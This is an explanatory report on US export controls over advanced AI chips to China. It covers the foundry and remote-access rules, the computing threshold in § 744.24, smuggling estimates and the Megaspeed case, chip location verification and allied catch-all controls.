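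BIS chose these tests because suppliers can verify them. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it is using, and it can work out the transistor count with the packager. Neither has to guess what the customer wants the chip for. Unlike an exporter under a catch-all control, a foundry needs a license even if it knows nothing suspicious about a chip, until it has evidence that the chip is harmless.

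It is less clear how strictly BIS applied the rule. In August 2026, a House member was still urging the government to enforce it, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

### The narrower routes since November 2026

BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. Its provisions on rented computing power drew most of the attention, but it also removed some of the ways to overcome the foundry presumption. The change affects designers located in countries where advanced chips need a license, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one.

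TSMC could previously check the technical characteristics of certain Chinese designs and conclude that they fell outside the controls. It can no longer do so for the affected customers, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. TSMC told its staff to halt those customers' orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customers obtained US licenses. It generally limited them to its older 28- and 40-nanometer processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. The list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, but no mainland Chinese company.

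A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers were still using TSMC's 7-nanometer process until that week, though Reuters could not verify this. If the source is right, the transistor tests had left a significant gap, and BIS had good reason to close it.

Most chips made at 16 nanometers or below are not AI processors. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) reports that the new presumption also covers chips for phones, televisions and cars. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on several news reports, lists the phone maker Xiaomi among the affected TSMC customers, and Baidu's chip unit and ByteDance among Samsung's. Industry sources expected BIS to license phone chips eventually. If it does, the rule will mainly delay phone makers, while BIS officials spend time on applications they intend to approve.

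### Why renting was not exporting

For most of the history of cloud computing, BIS did not treat rented computing power as an export. In January 2009 it concluded in an advisory opinion that the EAR did not cover providing computing capacity through grid or cloud services. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Similarly, BIS did not count a foreign customer's use of software on an American server as an export, as long as the customer could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

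This made sense for rules about goods, because the hardware stays where it is and the customer receives only the results of a calculation. But once BIS restricted AI chips, a Chinese company that could not buy a thousand of them could rent a thousand in Malaysia and train the same model.

In May 2025, BIS issued a policy statement that applied the older catch-all controls to part of this business. It warned that a license could be necessary if a company knew that advanced chips would train an AI model for a customer headquartered in China or another D:5 country, and that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning covered sales of chips to a data center operator, changes in how the operator used chips it already had, and help from US persons.

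The statement did not affect ordinary commercial training. For military work, it applied only if someone in the supply chain knew the model's purpose before the customer trained it, and a military customer is unlikely to disclose that to the company renting it computing power.

### How § 744.24 works

The November 2026 rule added § 744.24 to the EAR, and this section applies almost regardless of purpose. An exporter needs a license for advanced chips, or computers that contain them, if it knows at the time of the transaction that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent headquartered there, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts. Access through an intermediary also counts. As elsewhere in the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of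 a high probability.

BIS put the license requirement on the chips that make the rental possible and did not declare the rental itself an export, so the 2009 opinion still holds in a narrower form. Because the requirement covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, a data center in Virginia that rents chips to a Chinese company appears to be outside it.

Computing power counts as significant above 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the sum of the chips' total processing performance. Nvidia's H100 and H200 have the same computing speed and therefore the same TPP, about 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold.

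An operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing the chips between buildings, because the count covers "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A manufacturer also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign product. The EAR's *de minimis* provisions usually exempt foreign goods with only a small share of controlled American content, but § 744.24 has no such exemption.

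The control also applies after delivery. If a data center later starts providing significant computing power to a covered company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, and the operator or owner needs a license.

Suppose a Japanese operator buys 2,000 H100s in January 2027 to serve Japanese banks. The seller has no reason to expect Chinese customers, so § 744.24 does not apply. In March the operator rents 500 of the chips to the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese AI company. The rental totals 7.9 million TPP (500 × 15,800) and needs no license. In June the subsidiary asks for 300 more chips. That would bring the total to 12.64 million TPP, so the operator must get a license before it agrees, even though no chip has moved. It would need the license even if the extra chips were at a second site that works as one system with the first. The seller has done nothing wrong, because only its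 knowledge in January counts.

The answer changes if the subsidiary runs an online shop and uses the chips only to suggest products. BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those of retailers and social media companies, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat to national security. Unlike the rest of the rule, the exemption depends on what the chips are used for. Recommender systems can run on the same chips that train language models, and a customer could switch from one use to the other without the operator noticing.

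BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial it applies when a Chinese company wants to own the same chips in a data center abroad. The difference may be deliberate, since a government can cut off a rental more easily than it can recover a chip.

Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to covered companies have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The threat of losing future chips matters a good deal to operators that need each new generation, but much less to those that already have all the chips they want.

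### Were the earlier rentals legal?

BIS called § 744.24 "a logical extension of existing controls". The rule also comments on whether earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access were legal, in statements that Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". Wiley says that before November 2026, US export controls did not bar data centers from providing remote access, even to places where the chips themselves would have needed a license.

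Wiley has the stronger argument about the service itself. BIS published its opinion in 2009, stood by it in 2014 and left it in place through four years of chip controls. A company that relied on it would have a strong defense. A new license requirement with a 90-day deadline would also seem unnecessary if the rentals were already illegal.

The opinion does not settle every case, though, because it concerned computing services, not chip shipments. Since 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China. If a local firm owned a data center in Malaysia on paper, but a single Chinese company had planned, paid for and filled it, BIS could argue that the Chinese company was the real recipient of the chips. That argument would be much weaker against an ordinary cloud provider with one Chinese customer among hundreds.

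### Is 12 million the right number?

A threshold spares operators from investigating every small customer. A Chinese start-up that rents 50 chips is unlikely to train a leading model, and finding out what it was doing would be expensive for the operator. The threshold is also easy to apply, because operators bill their customers and so know how many chips each one rents.

The threshold looks reasonable for slowing the training of the most advanced models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, its language model of December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so DeepSeek's cluster had about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold. On 760 chips, the same work would take about five months. A company willing to wait that long could train a model of V3's class without anyone needing a license, but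 by late 2026 V3 is two years old.

The threshold is less well suited to the other activity that worries BIS, running trained models. Training needs many chips that work closely together, while a company can run copies of a finished model in separate places. It could rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators and stay below the threshold at every one.

TPP also measures speed, regardless of how long the chips run. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year gets more than five times as much computing as one that rents 1,500 for a month, but only the second customer exceeds the threshold. A limit on total chip-hours would fix this, although operators would have to keep a running total for each customer. BIS will also have to keep revising a fixed number as chips improve, as the 1990s limits on computer speed showed. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both the threshold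 and the method of adding up linked sites before the comment period closes in January 2027.

### Checking the customers

BIS expects data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They have to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. This check is broader than the license test, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Singaporean firm with a small Chinese shareholder will have to answer questions, but the shareholding alone does not create a license requirement.

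A company's headquarters is easier to check than its intentions. An operator can ask for ownership records and refuse customers that won't provide them. The Straits Times reports that TSMC now examines its customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in the United States and Europe.

These checks work best on companies that are honest about who owns them. BIS reported in 2025 that Chinese buyers had persistently used intermediaries and shell companies to get around the controls. When cloud services are sold through a reseller, the operator also has to find out about its customer's customers. Some of the checking falls to foreign firms that may never have dealt with American export law.

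Besides customer checks, the November rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement depends on the destination, so it applies even when the exporter has no suspicions about the buyer. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS released the rule on the same day that the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) issued a statement on their investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean buyer of Nvidia chips.

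*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. Both still need a license under § 744.24 if they plan to rent computing power above the threshold to a Chinese company.

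In its press release, BIS (2026) attributed the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule also puts pressure on foreign governments. If a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department will consider import restrictions and tighter licensing for it, and may add the companies involved to the Entity List.

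## Can sellers and governments find out where AI chips go and how they are used?

Most of the rules described so far apply when an AI chip is sold, but the chip can keep working for years and change hands several times. To enforce the rules, someone has to find out where the chips went and, for the rental and end-use controls, who is using them and for what.

### How many chips do smugglers bring into China?

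*Diversion and resale* (2026), a report from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimate of AI chip smuggling into China. It estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in computing power equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimated number of physical chips is lower, about 466,000, because many were newer and faster than the H100.

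The researchers made two estimates and blended them. For the first, they collected allegations of diverted or missing chips from indictments and press investigations, discounted them for error, and scaled up the result to account for undetected smuggling. They had little evidence on the detection rate and assumed it was between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent. This method gave 530,000 H100 equivalents. For the second, they multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by the volume each was likely to handle, which gave 700,000. Reporters can count these sellers because selling the chips is legal inside China and many sellers advertise online.

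The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from two cases, an indictment of employees of the American server maker Supermicro (141,000) and press reports about processors missing from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company (111,000). If both turned out to be badly wrong, any overall figure would have to rely mostly on the gray-market estimate.

Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100 equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch's researchers used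 the CNAS method for the gray market.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because customs offices can record the same shipment differently.

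Individual shipments are much harder to document. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips as part of larger contracts. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly, so it probably missed most of the trade. The evidence makes large-scale smuggling hard to doubt, but the true total could easily be half or double Epoch's central figure.

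### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

By November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars, according to the Departments of Commerce and Justice. There have been far fewer convictions.

The Supermicro indictment is the largest case. It alleges that employees sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that had no room to store or use most of them, and that brokers then moved the servers to China. The indictment explicitly mentions only $510 million of servers reaching China, all from a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Epoch AI infers from other passages that at least half of the $2.5 billion reached China.

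The case against Hao Global, a Texas company, ended in a plea deal. It covers 1,776 H100s, less than 1 percent of the total that Epoch compiled from allegations.

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would use their servers. Singapore does not enforce American export rules as such, but it can prosecute people for lying to a supplier.

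### What did Nvidia have to know about Megaspeed?

Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 processors, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the other 50,000 are suspected to have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit, and Epoch's model allows that none reached China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed.

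The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to its joint statement with the Justice Department. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed the company's chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. It had announced no charges by December 1, 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*.

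An Nvidia spokesperson defended the company by pointing out that the government had neither put Megaspeed on the Entity List nor issued an "is informed" letter about it, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House committees on December 1 that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it "believed was diverting or would divert chips ...", and that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted any.

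Even if that is true, it may not be enough, because a seller that is aware of a high probability of diversion already has knowledge under the EAR.

When Nvidia made these sales, exporters could generally ship advanced chips to a Singaporean company in Singapore or Malaysia without a license. Nvidia would have needed one if it knew, in this broad sense, that Megaspeed would send the chips on to China, or if Megaspeed's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. From January 2025, this ownership test was list-based for the most powerful chips, so a Chinese parent would trigger the license requirement whatever Nvidia knew, although prosecutors in a criminal case would still have to prove a willful violation. C4ADS found that Megaspeed has a network of owners who may have ties to China. Such ties are a reason to ask questions, but they do not establish that Megaspeed's ultimate parent has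 its headquarters in China.

Many young cloud companies placed enormous orders during the AI boom, so a two-year-old company that buys billions of dollars of processors is less suspicious than the bakery that orders a supercomputer. A better warning sign would be a customer that bought far more processors than its data centers could hold. Nvidia would have ignored an obvious red flag if it noticed such a gap and kept shipping, but finding the gap only after its last sale would not show what it knew earlier.

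The testimony of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, does not settle this. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the Republican majority, Huang could not recall what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed or why it stopped selling to the company, and he repeatedly referred questions to Nvidia's general counsel. The summary also says he was unfamiliar with military uses of Nvidia's technology, by his own account, and would defer to the government on them. But an employee's knowledge can count as the company's, so the files of the people who approved the sales are more important evidence than what Huang remembers.

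After the request for records in May 2025, Nvidia had clear reason to worry, and it stopped selling within weeks. The months before that are harder to judge, because the government was suspicious but Nvidia may not have been. An "is informed" letter would have removed that doubt immediately. Investigators may have wanted to avoid alerting a suspect, but if chips were already leaking, waiting could have let more through. Gioino reports that the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee has asked why the administration did not warn Nvidia, and that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, has asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025.

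House Democrats are also looking at how officials handled the case and have requested records on whether anyone halted the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). According to Public Trust Tracker's summary, the New York Times reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing permission from the head of BIS. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book".

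In 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A seller who knows that smuggling happens does not necessarily know that a particular sale will feed it, but will find the next red flag harder to explain away.

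### Few inspectors and many chips

BIS can check on a foreign buyer by sending an officer to see whether the goods are where they should be, but it has had very few officers to send. In 2023, CNAS researchers reported that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS's whole budget for fiscal year 2024 was $191 million, about 4 percent of the value of Megaspeed's imports. BIS may have more officers now, but the volume of chips has also grown. If Megaspeed's 136,000 processors came eight to a server, an officer who took one minute to record each server would need about seven working weeks for that one customer.

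Officers do not have to inspect every processor. If 50,000 of the 136,000 really were missing, an officer who picked ten serial numbers at random from the sales records and asked to see those processors would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1 percent were missing, the officer would need to check about 300 processors for a 95 percent chance of finding one missing. Sampling requires accurate sales records and a host government that lets American officials in, as Singapore did.

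An inspection shows only where the machines are that day. Epoch AI's database includes a $120 million order for 2,400 chips that a broker arranged for a Chinese appliance company. The order's size triggered a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed, but the database still lists the chips among those that allegedly reached China.

### Measuring how far away a chip is

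Location verification would let a company or government check on chips more often without visiting them. Each chip stores a secret key. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key and returns. The server then checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. The signature identifies the chip, and the operator cannot prepare it in advance because the number is new each time.

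The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. In a 10-millisecond round trip, a signal can travel at most 3,000 kilometers, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers. Light in optical fiber covers only about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the realistic limit is about 1,000 kilometers. The chip is usually closer still, because cables wind and signing the number takes time. An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer.

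How useful this is depends on where the server is. Hong Kong and Hainan are both well over 1,500 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is not in any major Chinese city. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive within about a millisecond to rule out China.

A chip that does not respond may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or disconnected from the internet. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another device could then respond in its place.

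The larger limitation is that a processor's distance does not show who is using it or for what purpose. A processor in Malaysia sends the same reply whether a local bank or a Chinese AI company is renting it, and whether it is being used to design missiles or recommend products to shoppers. Regular checks might have shown what happened to the 50,000 processors missing from Megaspeed, but not who was using the other 86,000.

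That requires data center operators to identify their customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without a "know your customer" scheme or something similar. This is probably right for the rental threshold, which depends on who the customer is and how many chips it rents. Such a scheme would not be enough for a catch-all on weapons work, because the operator's records would show the customer's name and bill but not what the customer's programs do.

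### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make checks on chips' locations compulsory. It had not become law as of December 4, 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott had agreed the day before to attach it and two other export control bills to the annual defense bill, giving congressional leaders the last approval they needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) describes this as Scott's first signal of support. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for more than half a century.

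As Faisal describes it, the act would require the Commerce Department to make companies either track where exported AI chips are or monitor inventories of them. The draft allows for inspections of facilities, statements by companies, or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The department's choice among these matters a great deal, because a front company would readily sign a false statement.

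Nvidia's position on whether tracking is feasible has been unclear. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it, though never in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions about this. It became difficult to argue that tracking is impossible after November 30. On that day, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits (Faisal).

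The security objection is more serious. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, that building secret access or a remote off switch into chips would give hackers a weakness to exploit. A distance check needs neither, since the chip only has to sign a number. But software that communicates with an outside server can have bugs, and spies would want access to a database of where the world's AI chips are.

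Customers may also object that a foreign government should not know where their computers are. A distance check can be coarse enough to reveal little more than the country, which the seller should know already. Detailed inventories and audits reveal much more, so using signals from the chips is the least intrusive version of the policy. Some buyers will be suspicious anyway. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and shutdown functions in the H20. Nvidia denied having built them. Tracking could push such buyers toward chips from other countries, although that matters less for customers who are already barred from buying Nvidia's best chips.

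### Would allied catch-alls cover AI training?

Allied governments also have catch-all controls, but theirs still apply only to weapons or military uses. Under Article 4 of the European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation, an exporter of unlisted goods needs authorization if the authorities tell it that the goods may be for weapons of mass destruction, for military end use in a country under an arms embargo, or for use as parts in illegally exported military goods. An exporter that is aware of such a use must notify the authorities, as under the Australia Group's guidelines.

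As worded, the military part of the catch-all does not appear to cover China. European leaders declared an arms embargo on China in 1989, but the regulation counts only embargoes based on a formal decision or common position of the EU's Council, a decision of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding United Nations resolution.

Japan's catch-all control requires a license for unlisted goods when the exporter learns of a link to weapons of mass destruction or the trade ministry informs it of one. In October 2025 Japan widened a separate part of the control that covers conventional weapons. Exporters sending certain sensitive goods to most countries must now apply for a license if they know of a link to such weapons, even if the ministry hasn't contacted them.

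A Chinese company that trains a very large model to write software or answer questions would therefore not trigger either catch-all, however many chips it used. European and Japanese officials could still refuse a license for a powerful computer on their ordinary control lists. They could also use the catch-all if they learned that the model was for designing nuclear weapons. But neither law has rules like the American ones that treat a certain amount of computing power as the forbidden use.

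The Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment do not fill this gap because, unlike the American factory provision, they cover only listed equipment, regardless of what the buyer intends to make with it. Since September 2023 the Netherlands has required licenses for some of the advanced lithography machines that ASML makes to print circuits on silicon. It added older models in 2024 and some measuring and inspection equipment in 2025. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its list in July 2023. Neither country's rules name China.

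Congress wants the allies to tighten their controls further. The MATCH Act, another bill attached to the defense bill, would restrict sales and servicing of equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls. According to Faisal, negotiators replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for US permission.

### Pressure on countries that tolerate evasion

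The United States can also pressure the governments of countries that chips pass through. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). That July, Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship advanced American AI chips. It used the catch-all provision of its strategic trade law, which let it act while it was still considering whether to add the chips to its control list.

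The November 2026 rule added the threat of penalties to such requests. Besides import restrictions and tighter licensing, BIS may downgrade a country's status in the US export control system and temporarily ban exports to foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion. These penalties give a government that wants American chips for its own data centers a strong incentive to comply.

Foreign governments can help stop chip smuggling more easily than they can help stop unlicensed rentals. Malaysian customs officers can stop a crate of servers at a port under Malaysian law. But a Malaysian data center that rents chips to a Chinese company without a US license may have broken no local law, in which case Malaysia's government would have to decide whether to enforce American policy against it. On November 20, President Trump threatened "tremendous penalties" for companies that put data centers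 in other countries, but he gave no details and said that officials had not yet heard about the plan, according to EconoTimes.
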